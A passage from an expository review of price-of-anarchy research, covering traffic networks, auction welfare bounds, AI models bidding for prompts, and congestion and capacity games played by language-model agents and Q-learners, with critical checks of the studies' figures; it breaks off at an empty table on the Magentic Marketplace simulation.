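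Neither of Google's times is the optimum. No planner could give everyone a nearly empty road at rush hour, so 1.22 is probably too high an estimate of the price of anarchy. The figure of 1.11 is closer to a measure of regret, because the time in heavy traffic is that of the fastest trip open to one driver, given where everyone else is driving. At an equilibrium every driver already has such a trip, so this ratio would be 1 however much time a planner could save. This happens in Pigou's example, where the price of anarchy is 4/3.

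Later that year, the same team's *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) used the same data with more optimistic trip times, which left out waiting at stops and stations. The upper limit rose from 1.22 to 1.34, and the ratio for public transport rose from about 1 to 1.18, although the students' journeys were the same. The new limit is still far below 2.15, the worst case for delays with d = 4. A ratio of 2.15 would have added about 17 minutes to the average trip.

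The team also estimated each student's regret. They grouped students who lived within about 400 metres of each other, left within the same 20 minutes, went to the same school and used the same kind of transport. A student's regret was how much longer their trip took than the fastest in the group. The median was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, for trips that averaged around 29 minutes. For 95% of students, regret was at most 22 minutes.

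These figures leave out the fastest student in each group, which raises the average, but they also ignore any faster route that nobody in the group took, which lowers it. Some students may also have preferred a cheaper or cooler route to a faster one. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. Many students had settled into a routine that was several minutes slower than a neighbour's, so stable behaviour in a log does not prove that the agents are at an equilibrium.

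### Highways in Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, did calculate an optimum for highways in Eastern Massachusetts. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012, but no car counts or destinations. They reconstructed the missing data in five steps.

1. They converted speeds into numbers of cars with a standard traffic model.
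2. They made a first estimate of how many drivers wanted to travel between each pair of places.
3. They assumed that traffic was at equilibrium and searched for the delay function that came closest to explaining the observed traffic on that assumption.
4. They adjusted the demand until the model's equilibrium resembled the observed traffic.
5. They computed the optimal traffic for these delays and this demand.

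For the evening period in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5, which means that a planner could have cut total travel time by about a third. The average was similar in three versions of the network, with 8, 22 and 74 nodes. But with 22 nodes, the daily ratio ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2, and it had no obvious correlation with the daily ratio for 74 nodes, although the larger network contains the smaller one. The ratio for a single day thus depends heavily on how much of the network the analyst includes.

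Under the classical bounds, delays with d = 4 cannot produce a ratio above 2.15 at equilibrium. The ratio was higher on the worst days, so either delays rose more steeply than that or the estimate was off. The method infers delays by assuming that drivers are at equilibrium, so it cannot test whether they were. If drivers stay on a slow road out of habit, the method will tend to underestimate the delay on that road.

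Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the method on a benchmark network for Anaheim, California, for which they had the true delays and demand. The method recovered the delay function closely. To test the demand adjustment, they started with demand figures that were off by up to 20%. The adjustment removed more than half of the mismatch with the observed traffic but brought the demand figures only slightly closer to the true values. A model can therefore reproduce traffic well with the wrong demand. Zhang and colleagues describe all their Massachusetts results as estimates only.

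The Singapore range includes buses and trains and relies on Google's trip times, while the Massachusetts figure covers only highways and relies on a computed optimum. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that drivers in Singapore route themselves better than drivers in Massachusetts.

### Auctions with hidden values

An analyst of an auction can see the bids, but the optimum depends on the bidders' private values. The traditional approach infers each bidder's value by finding the one that would make the observed bid optimal, which requires strong assumptions and a lot of data. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) avoids this inference. It derives a lower bound on welfare, as a share of the optimum, that holds for all values and equilibria that could have produced the observed bids.

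For a first-price auction, this guarantee depends on a single number, μ. For each bidder, the analyst averages the highest bid among its rivals, which is roughly the price of winning. The largest of these averages, divided by the average winning bid, is μ. Welfare is then at least

(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

of the optimum. In a first-price auction μ is at most 1, which gives the familiar 63%. At μ = 0.5 the guarantee is 79%. When μ is low, every bidder could have won for much less than winners usually paid. A bidder who still let the item go cannot have valued it very highly, so little welfare can have been lost.

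Hoy and colleagues extended the method to the advertising auctions of Microsoft's search engine Bing and applied it to a week of bids on eleven search phrases. The method guaranteed between 78% and 83% of the best possible welfare for nine phrases, and 51% and 32% for the other two. Worst-case theory gives no guarantee for auctions with Bing's ranking rule, so even 32% is an improvement. With a 32% guarantee, the auction could have lost as much as 68% of the best possible welfare, but the actual loss may have been smaller. The method again assumes an equilibrium, so it does not cover agents that are still learning how to bid.

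### AI models that bid for prompts

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (October 2026), Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this kind of analysis to a platform that auctions each user's prompt to AI models. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. A model's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its running cost. The platform does not need to know which model is good at what, because the bids are supposed to reveal it.

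As in any first-price auction, the models bid less than their full value, a practice called bid shading. If all models shade by the same proportion, the one with the highest value still wins and the auction loses no welfare. It loses welfare only when a better model shades so much that a weaker one outbids it. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, bidders have no reason to shade, but they have to trust the platform to report that bid honestly.

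Without further assumptions, a first-price auction guarantees 63% of the optimum. Trivedi and colleagues argue that markets for AI models usually do better because several models can handle most prompts almost equally well. They call this a competitive floor. Let M be the average of the highest value for each prompt, and suppose that at least two models always value the prompt at αM or more. The winning bid cannot then stay below αM, because at least one of these models would gain by raising its bid. No model bids above its value, so the winner's value is at least αM too. Of the remaining (1 − α)M, the usual proof still secures a share of 1 − 1/e. Adding the two amounts and dividing by M gives a guarantee of

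(1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α = 0.5, this is 0.632 + 0.184, or about 82%. With α = 1 it is 100%.

In practice, some prompts are so unusual that only one model can answer them well. Models cannot tell exactly when they lack a rival, so they shade more in general. Suppose at least m models reach the floor, except on a share ε of prompts. The guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α(1/e − S), where S = [ε^(m−1) · (m − (m−1)ε)]^(1/m)

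If S is larger than 1/e, the floor doesn't improve the guarantee, which stays at 63%. With only two models at the floor, S exceeds 1/e once the floor fails on about 7% of prompts. The guarantee holds up much better with more competitors. With α = 0.9 and a floor that fails on 10% of prompts, the guarantee is 63% for two models, 74% for four and 84% for sixteen.

### The simulation with 110 models

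Trivedi and colleagues tested the theory on EmbedLLM, a public dataset with more than 30,000 prompts and the scored answers of 112 language models. They dropped two models of unknown size. To estimate a model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, they averaged its scores on the 16 most similar prompts. They then subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 clusters by content. Each simulated bidder knew the prompt's cluster, its own value for the prompt, and how its rivals' values and bids were distributed within the cluster.

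A solver then searched for an equilibrium. All bidders started by bidding their full value, then took turns adjusting their bids towards the most profitable response to the others' current bids, until the bids stopped changing or 100 rounds had passed. The table compares the result with simpler ways of assigning prompts. The right-hand column gives each method's result on the cluster where it did worst.

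| How prompts are assigned | Welfare, share of optimum | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| All to the best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| To the best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The auction outperforms the rule of using the best model for each cluster partly because bidders know their value for the individual prompt, while the rule uses only the cluster. A central router with the bidders' estimates for every prompt would reach 100% by definition. The auction's 99.2% shows that bid shading wasted less than 1% of the welfare.

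The competitive-floor formula uses only the distribution of values, and it guarantees this market at least 79.9% of the optimum. The measured result is well above that, but such guarantees do separate safer markets from riskier ones. Trivedi and colleagues generated random markets of 2 to 25 models and grouped them by their guarantee. Where the guarantee was 63–64%, all but the worst 0.1% of markets reached at least 82% of the optimum, even at adversarial equilibria. Where it was 90% or more, the corresponding minimum was 96%.

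The guarantee may also be low because it does not assume that the models' values are independent once the prompt is known. If they were, the stronger bound of 86.5% would apply, and Trivedi and colleagues prove that this bound still holds approximately when the values are nearly independent. In the data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value on average, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. However, each value is an average over similar prompts, which makes the prompt look like a better predictor than it is.

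### How the adversarial equilibrium works

A market can have several equilibria, and a solver may happen to find a good one. Trivedi and colleagues therefore solved every market twice, once with an adversarial search. In that search, a bidder considers all bids that would earn at least 95% of the highest possible profit and moves towards the one that gives the lowest welfare. For example, if a model's best bid would earn it 0.100 on average, and a lower bid would earn 0.096 but let a weaker rival win more often, the search picks the lower bid.

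This works as a stress test because real bidders rarely bid perfectly. The search allows each bidder a relative regret of up to 5% and looks for the bids within that limit that reduce total welfare the most. If high welfare had depended on perfect bidding, or on a lucky choice between almost equally good bids, it would have dropped sharply. In the full market it fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

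The search may not find the worst equilibrium. Each bidder does as much damage as it can alone, given the current bids, but several bidders together might do more. Because every bidder starts by bidding its full value, the search may also miss equilibria that bidders would not reach by lowering their bids. The 79.9% guarantee, however, covers every exact equilibrium in which no model bids above its value.

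### When one model has no close rival

Trivedi and colleagues also compared four hand-picked markets of four models each. The highest value for a prompt averages about 0.55 in each market, so the markets differ mainly in how strong the competition is. The losses are for adversarial equilibria.

| Market | Runner-up's value below the highest | Winner's shading | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
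| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |

The 5.1% loss arises when Yi-34B-Chat, a generalist, faces three weaker models. It can shade heavily because it rarely has a serious rival, but it sometimes shades too much and loses a prompt it should have won. Replacing one niche model with a second generalist cuts the loss to 0.8%, even though half of the models are still weak. Winners in that market shade more than winners among the four generalists with different strengths, yet less welfare is lost, which confirms that heavy shading alone does little harm.

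The courier agents collided over parking slots because their models were similar, but here similarity helps. Only one model has to win each prompt, so if two are equally good, it hardly matters which one wins, and each keeps the other from shading too far. Similarity helps less if the models also fail on the same prompts, because the floor then drops for all of them at once.

A platform can supply the missing rival by entering a model of its own and publicly bidding that model's full value. In simulated markets with the strongest model and five random rivals, all but the worst 0.1% of markets reached welfare of at least 94% at adversarial equilibria. Adding a platform model from the upper half of the ranking raised that minimum to 96%. Excluding weak models before the auction had a similar effect, but excluding too many reduced welfare. When only the best model for each cluster could bid,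 average welfare fell to about 91%.

### Computed bidders and real ones

The bidders in this study are strategies that a solver computed from recorded scores, not language models. The study therefore tests the structure of a market, meaning how far the models' abilities overlap and how much bid shading this allows. Testing how language models bid requires markets where they do the trading themselves. Trivedi and colleagues note that agents that are still learning, or that follow simple rules of thumb, could do considerably worse or better than any equilibrium.

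The simulation also treats the bidders' estimates of their own performance as perfect, because it calculates the optimum from the same estimates they bid on. A real model may be overconfident, in which case it would bid too much and win prompts that another model would have answered better. The 99.2% does not include this loss. The guarantee does not cover it either, because it applies only when nobody bids above their value.

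An operator of a real market could check some of this by estimating the models' regret from its logs, using the rewards they earn to estimate their values. The adversarial search allowed for a relative regret of up to 5%, so if the real models have a relative regret of 30%, the operator can't use the simulated figure of 98.8% to judge that market.

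## Congestion experiments with AI agents

In a congestion experiment, the agents make their own choices, whereas a solver chose the bids in the prompt auctions of Trivedi and colleagues. The tester writes the rule that sets the payoff for using each resource, and so can calculate the equilibrium and the optimum without having to estimate demand and delays, as a real road network would require. The agents then play for many rounds, and the tester checks the log to see whether they spread out, settle into stable choices or keep crowding the same resources.

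### A road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new road makes every trip longer. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing*, had 18 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o play a routing game based on this network for 40 rounds. At first there are two routes. Each has a narrow segment, which costs every user 10 points per agent on it, and a wide segment, which always costs 210, so an agent on a route with n users pays 10n + 210 points. At equilibrium nine agents take each route and everyone pays 300. The total of 5,400 is also the lowest possible.

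The second network adds a free bridge between the two routes, which lets an agent use both narrow segments and skip both wide ones. A narrow segment costs only 180 points even with all 18 agents on it, so the bridge is the cheapest way to travel whatever the others do. Once everyone takes it, each agent pays 180 + 180 = 360 points, 60 more than before the bridge opened. No agent can do better by switching alone, because returning to its old route would cost 390.

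With the bridge, the total cost at equilibrium is 18 × 360 = 6,480. To minimize this total, a planner would send only two agents over the bridge and eight along each old route. The cost would be 200 for each of the two agents on the bridge and 310 for each of the other sixteen, for a total of 5,360. The price of anarchy is therefore 6,480/5,360, or about 1.21, far below the worst case of 5/2 for linear costs.

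Agents that are not at equilibrium can do worse than this, even in the network without the bridge. If 17 agents take one route and one takes the other, the 17 each incur a cost of 380 and the last incurs 220, for a total of 6,680. That is 24% above the optimum, in a game whose price of anarchy is 1 if agents do not randomise. Such splits occurred. In one sample history that Goodyear and colleagues print, 13 agents took the lower route in round 1, 17 took the upper route in round 2, and 14 took the lower route in round 3. After each round, most agents on the crowded route saw that it was crowded and switched to the other.

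The 18 agents would have done better by each flipping a fair coin every round to choose a route. On average, each would then share its route with 8.5 others and pay 305, less than 2% above the optimum.

### How the history is written

A language model's only information about earlier rounds is in its prompt, so the experimenter has to decide how to describe those rounds. Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of this description. It was either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a summary that listed each round's result. It gave either the agent's payoffs (400 points minus the cost) or its regrets. It covered either the routes of all agents or only those of the agent being prompted. The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge, on average, with each of the eight formats.

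| What the history contains | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own routes | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own routes | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The number at equilibrium is 18. Groups of 18 people averaged 14.8 in a 2009 laboratory experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, which supplied the networks and instructions. The same model in the same game can therefore be much further from the theoretical prediction than people are, or much closer to it, depending on the format of its memory.

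Without the bridge, average counts are misleading. In most formats each route had about nine users on average, as at equilibrium, but with full transcripts the counts swung widely around that average. In a typical round, the less crowded route held about 15% of the agents with transcripts and about 40% with summaries. It would hold 41% if each agent chose by coin flip, so on this measure summaries brought GPT-4o roughly level with chance. Regret was four to five times lower with summaries than with transcripts.

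Summaries moved the agents towards equilibrium in both networks. Payoffs rose sharply in the network without the bridge, where the equilibrium is optimal, but generally fell in the network with it, where equilibrium payoffs are below the optimum. Goodyear and colleagues were testing whether the agents would play as theory predicts, so their charts for the bridge network mark lower payoffs as the desirable result. Someone testing agents for a real shared resource would want higher payoffs instead.

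The agents' written reasoning may partly explain why transcripts did badly. One agent noticed crowding on the upper route and predicted that many drivers would switch to the lower one, but then switched to it too. With transcripts, agents also tended to react only to the round just played. Goodyear and colleagues call these observations anecdotal, since they come from one agent in the last round of one run per format. A later paper, *State Design Matters* (2026), also found that summarising the history improved language models' play in multi-step tasks, though these were not congestion games.

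A developer who changes how an agent stores its history may change how a whole population of agents uses a road or a server. Developers can learn about a product from a congestion test only if the test agents use the same memory system as the product.

### Equilibrium, optimum or neither, depending on the prompt

*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) simulated 40 commuters who all have to be at work at 9:00 and share a road with a bottleneck. The trip takes 30 minutes without traffic, and the bottleneck lets one car through per minute. An agent loses 1 point for each minute it arrives early, 3 for each minute of travel, and 10 for each minute it is late. In theory, arrivals should end up evenly spread between 8:24 and 9:04. After 40 simulated days, the agents' arrivals were spread almost evenly between 8:30 and 9:07, and the share who came late had fallen from over 40% to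 16%.

This result came partly from the prompt, in which Liu and colleagues told the agents that other commuters were also adjusting their departure times and that people are reluctant to change their habits. When the researchers removed the reminder about other commuters, the agents tended to leave earlier, meet congestion and then leave even earlier.

The commute was still inefficient after the agents reached the predicted pattern. In the last ten days, 97% of departures fell between 8:00 and 8:15, so nearly 40 cars reached a bottleneck that passes 15 in that time. If the agents had left one minute apart, they could have arrived at the same times without queuing.

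A different prompt can lead agents to the optimum instead of the equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used Google's Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, a standard model of competition in which each participant chooses a quantity. In their version, each unit of a resource is worth 15 to its user, and its cost equals the total number of units that all agents use. At equilibrium, two agents each use 5 units and earn 5 × (15 − 10) = 25. If both used 3.75 units instead, each would earn 3.75 × (15 − 7.5) = 28.1, and their combined earnings would be as high as possible.

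Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit reached the equilibrium. Given a longer horizon and a hint that both sides could gain, they reached the optimum. In one run both started at 5 units, one agent cut its use to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers forced the other agent's use up, the first agent retaliated for one round and then went back to cooperating. It raised its use again towards the end of the game, when little future cooperation was left to protect.

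It is hard to say how much of this cooperation came from the model rather than the prompt. Yao and colleagues print a prompt for a second game, in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. It explains how everyone saves money if all bids fall together, and it instructs the agent to signal with a low bid and punish a rival that exploits it, which is close to giving the agent the solution. The bidders' gain also comes at the seller's expense. Two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 bid 0.5 at equilibrium and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they earn 0.9 each, but the seller's revenue drops from 1 to 0.2 and the total, including the seller, stays at 2. Yao and colleagues count only the bidders' payoffs in the social optimum.

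The cooperation also disappeared when there were more agents and each could see only the total of everyone's choices. The agents became erratic, even though that total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff. In the routing game, by contrast, GPT-4o played more steadily when it did not see the others' routes. Whether agents do better when they see their rivals' choices seems to depend on the game, the model and what the prompt asks for.

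### Overload in the capacity game

In Arthur's El Farol problem, each person decides whether to visit a bar that may be too full. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson replaced the bar with a resource of fixed capacity and its visitors with language models. They ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two.

In every round, each agent either requests a unit or holds back. If the requests fit the capacity, agents that requested a unit win a point and those that held back lose one. If the requests exceed it, the scores are reversed. This scoring follows the minority game. With four agents and a capacity of two, the possible outcomes are as follows.

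| Agents requesting | Capacity | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unused | 0 |
| 1 | half used | 1 |
| 2 | fully used | 2 |
| 3 | overloaded | 1 |
| 4 | overloaded | 0 |

In this setting, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for groups of smaller models from the same three developers.

In the baseline, each agent requests at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests with probability 1/2. Three agents request in four of the 16 equally likely outcomes and all four request in one, so overload occurs in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25%. With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent requests with probability 1/3. The probability that no agent requests is 8/27 and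 the probability that exactly one does is 12/27, so overload occurs in the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%.

Both groups compare poorly with this baseline, but it describes what a planner would tell the agents to do, and an agent that wants points has no reason to comply. In the game with four agents, suppose the other three flip coins to decide whether to request. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the others does, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back wins only if all three others request, which happens one time in eight. Every agent should therefore request more often than in the baseline.

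### How much of the overload comes from the incentives

The fairer comparison is with agents that pursue the stated payoff perfectly. Suppose all of them request with the same probability p. This is an equilibrium if requesting and holding back are equally likely to win. With three agents and a capacity of one, requesting wins if neither of the other two requests, and holding back wins if both do, so

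(1 − p)² = p²

The solution is p = 1/2, and overload then occurs in 50% of rounds. For four agents and a capacity of two, the condition is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

Each agent requests with probability p ≈ 0.653, the value at which the chance that at most one of the other three agents requests equals the chance that all three do. Three or four agents then request in about 57% of rounds.

The smaller models thus overloaded the resource 53.8% of the time, slightly less often than ideal payoff-seeking players would at this equilibrium. The larger models overloaded it about 16 percentage points more often than ideal players would. About 26 of the 41 points between the larger models and the random baseline would also occur with ideal players, because the scoring rewards agents that hold back when the resource is overloaded. Only the rest could come from flaws in the models.

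Even this split depends on which equilibrium one picks. No agent can gain by switching if the same two agents request in every round, which never causes an overload, or if the same three do, which always causes one. Any overload rate between 0 and 100% is therefore consistent with equilibrium play. The number of winners is a better guide. It is two at the optimum and one at the worst equilibrium, for a price of anarchy of 0.5.

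Changing the rules so that holding back always scores zero would separate the two causes. This would match Arthur's original story, in which people who stay at home simply have a quiet evening. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent would use the resource with probability 1/2 in the symmetric equilibrium. The resource would then be overloaded in 31.25% of rounds, the same rate as random choice. If language models still overloaded it in 70% of rounds, the excess would come from the models rather than the rules.

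### Larger models and personalities

Mori and Johnson's finding that more capable models do worse comes from a weak comparison. Across the 43 runs, they changed the number of agents, the capacity, the personality prompts and the source of randomness as well as model size. They warn that these differences may account for part of the gap, and they give no margins of error.

Another of the paper's results seems inconsistent with the 72.5% figure. At least three of the four agents are requesting in an overloaded round, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent must have been part of an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper reports that 19 of the 20 agents in its large-model runs with four agents belong to a cluster of 42 whose members were part of an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. Nineteen agents near 54% would pull the cluster's average above 21% even if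 the other 23 were never part of an overload. Either the two figures come from different runs, or one of them is wrong.

The pilot by Chong and colleagues gives some support to the direction of this finding. Eleven copies of the stronger Gemini model spread out less well than eleven copies of the weaker one. None of these models is current, so a developer with a newer one would have to run the test again.

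Personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. Each agent received either no character or a one- or two-sentence description of a trait such as caution or optimism. With three agents on large models and a capacity of one, groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents that expected trends to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the rate would be 50%. The difference between the cautious group's result and the random baseline of 25.9% is within the noise for a run of this length.

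Low overload also left some agents without resources for long periods. Among agents that seldom requested a unit, the longest stretch without obtaining one averaged 73.5 rounds, and three agents never obtained one in 100 rounds. For a machine that needs power or bandwidth, this amounts to a breakdown, but it would never trigger an overload alarm.

Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 agents by behaviour into three types (aggressive, conservative and opportunistic), which they call tribes. However, the agents could not communicate and did not know who else was playing. The apparent tribes also reflect, to a large extent, the personalities that the researchers wrote into the prompts. Of the agents prompted to be cautious, 58% ended up in the conservative type, and 73% of those prompted to be optimistic ended up in the opportunistic one.

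### Seven very small models

Johnson, who was second author on that study, examined the same game in a solo paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026). He used seven agents, capacities from one to six, and six small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. He compared five levels of sophistication.

1. Every agent flips a coin weighted to the ratio of capacity to population.
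2. The agents are identical but adapt to their results.
3. The agents run on different models and do not adapt.
4. They run on different models and adapt.
5. They also form groups with agents that behave like them.

When capacity was below half the population, the weighted coins of level 1 caused the least overload and level 2 caused the most. At capacities of four or more, levels 4 and 5 had the least overload, close to zero. Forming groups reduced overload when the resource was scarce but increased it when the resource was plentiful. In runs with 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity-to-population ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson concludes that this ratio, which an operator knows in advance, determines whether sophistication helps, with the crossover near 0.5.

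A crossover near 0.5 is less surprising given how the agents decide. In each round, a model receives recent demand as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. Separate code with access to the capacity converts this prediction into a probability that demand will fit. Each agent also has a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far it follows the forecast. If the forecast gives a 70% chance that demand will fit, an agent at 1 requests with probability 0.7 and an agent at 0 requests with probability 0.3. An agent at 0.5 requests with probability 0.5 whatever its model predicts.

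The seven starting values are evenly spaced and average 0.5, so if all the models made the same forecast, an average of 3.5 agents would request, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. Johnson reports that demand stayed around three to four as capacity rose. That demand would overload a capacity of two most of the time and a capacity of five rarely. Demand from the weighted coins rises with capacity, and they overload it about a third of the time in both cases (32% and 36%). The overload rates of the two populations must therefore cross somewhere near the middle. At high capacity, the models almost never overload the resource, but they also leave much of it unused.

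Johnson's claim that some agents profit while the system fails needs the same care. At a capacity of one, the group-forming agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while those among them that followed their forecasts won in 84.2%. But under the scoring rule, only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round, so in at least three quarters of all rounds these agents won by going without the resource. Their win rate is therefore little evidence of who would get to charge a car.

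Johnson defends the small models as realistic, because phones, cars and medical devices will run small models locally, without a reliable connection. This is a fair argument for the size of the population but a less convincing one for the choice of models, which take up between about 0.25 and 0.8 gigabytes, while he estimates that such devices hold models of one to four gigabytes. More importantly, the models are never given the rules of the game or told that a limit exists, and they do not reason about other agents. They only predict numbers inside a program that Johnson wrote, and a separate layer of the program creates the groups. The level that performs best under scarcity uses no language model at all, only a weighted coin flip, with the weight set by someone who knows the capacity and the number of agents. The study is good evidence of how such a mechanism behaves, but not of how agents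 that read their instructions and plan would behave.

For that step Johnson relies on the 72.5% from the earlier capacity game, with all its uncertainty about model size.

### Agents that can talk

The agents in these capacity games decide without communicating. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) instead placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a two-dimensional grid containing a bar and let them send messages to others nearby. The prompt set no task or payoff. It gave only the agent's location and, if the agent was inside the bar, whether the bar was comfortable. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside.

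The agents went anyway, often after gathering outside and inviting one another. In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above the threshold. Agents inside chose to stay put in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and told the others that it was making room.

The bar was over its limit for much of the later part of each run, but only by a few agents. By the measure used in the capacity game, this population would look like a near-total failure. An excess this small would be tolerable on a server that slows down a little beyond its limit, but not on a power line that trips. A test should therefore record how large the overloads are as well as how often they happen. The messages can't be credited with keeping the excess small, because this setting also differs from the silent capacity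 games in almost every other way, including the lack of a payoff and the time it takes to walk to the bar.

### Simple learners in Braess's network

Language models are slow and expensive to run, which is why the experiments above have at most 40 agents. With simpler programs, researchers can run larger groups for much longer and change one setting at a time. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulates 100 Q-learners in a Braess network for 100,000 rounds. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route. In this study, it chose a route at random 1% of the time and otherwise took the one with the lowest estimate. After each trip, it moves that route's estimate towards the actual travel time by a fraction called the learning rate. If the estimate is 2 and the trip took 1.5, a learner with a rate of 0.6 lowers its estimate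 to 1.7, and one with a rate of 0.01 lowers it to 1.995.

In this network, everyone's travel time is 2 at the equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. The learners did not settle at either, and their travel times rose slowly towards the equilibrium, dropped suddenly towards the optimum and rose slowly again. The cycle arises because a learner updates its estimate only for the route it has used. Its estimates for the other routes become outdated, so many learners discover at about the same time that an old route has become fast. Average travel time over the cycle was lower than at the equilibrium, especially with learning rates between about 0.6 and 0.8. When the learners also promptly received information about the routes they had not taken, the cycles shrank and travel times rose.

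These gains depended on every learner having the same settings. If 99 learners have a rate of 0.6, the designer of the last one does best with a rate of about 0.01. If all the others have a very low rate, a high one does better. No common rate gave every designer a reason to keep it, and when designers chose their own rates, little or none of the gain over the equilibrium remained. A test in which every agent has the same settings can thus show cooperation that would not survive competition between developers. Carissimo and colleagues point out that earlier studies of learning algorithms, including those on price-fixing, mostly gave all their agents identical settings.

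Differences between learners also determine which of them bear higher costs. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) ran 200 Q-learners in another Braess network, with 100 starting from each of two places. The total cost at equilibrium was 300 before the new link opened and 400 afterwards. The researchers divided the cost in each round by the optimum and called the result the "price of learning", which measures realised efficiency while the agents are still adapting.

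Neither group had a lasting advantage when both learned at the same rate, but when one learned up to five times as fast, its members had shorter trips from the time the link opened through the end of the run. The price of learning stayed about the same, so the total did not reflect this difference between the groups.

Michailidis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. The equilibrium there is optimal both before and after the North–South line opened in 2018, and would remain so with a further, hypothetical line. Each new line lowers the total cost at equilibrium and narrows the gap between commuters from the west and the east. Agents with equal learning rates eventually reached the optimal total cost, but the price of learning first rose well above 1. With very unequal rates, it stayed above 1 for thousands of rounds. After the hypothetical line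 opened, some combinations of rates never reached the optimum, and the group that learned more slowly continued to have longer journeys than the equilibrium predicts. The price of anarchy of 1 therefore rules out harm from selfish choices in this network only once agents have finished learning.

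## Simulated markets under scale and shocks

In the congestion experiments, an agent decides little more than which road to take or whether to request a unit. An agent that shops or runs a business also has to find trading partners, judge what they tell it, agree on a price and pay. Testers use simulated markets, which include these steps, to see how outcomes change as the market grows or after a shock such as a jump in demand, a wave of false news or an influx of dishonest traders.

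### One purchase in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents buy for invented customers and service agents sell for invented businesses. One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and her assistant has to complete four steps.

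1. It writes a search query, and the market returns the names and short descriptions of matching restaurants, ten to a page.
2. It messages the restaurants it chooses, for instance to ask about live music. Their agents answer from their own records.
3. A restaurant that wants the order sends a proposal with items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying for it. It does not have to wait for the other restaurants to reply.

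The customer's utility from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22. Buying them for $10 at a restaurant with both amenities gives a utility of 12, while paying $10 at a restaurant without live music gives a utility of −10. Consumer welfare is the sum of utilities over all completed purchases.

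The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with four simple rules that use the records directly. The first picks at random among businesses that sell the requested items. The second picks the cheapest of these but ignores amenities. The third picks at random among businesses that have all the requested items and amenities. The fourth, the optimum, picks the cheapest of those.

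With perfect search, where each assistant receives the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 came very close to the optimum. It also beat choosing at random among fully suitable businesses, so it must have compared prices. When assistants had to search for themselves, the commercial models still beat the two rules that ignore amenities. The weakest model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without a clear criterion.

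### A hundred search results instead of three

Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results an assistant received from 3 to 100 in the medium restaurant market. The table gives approximate values from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's online summary of the study. The optimum is about 2,200.

| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
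|---|---|---|---|
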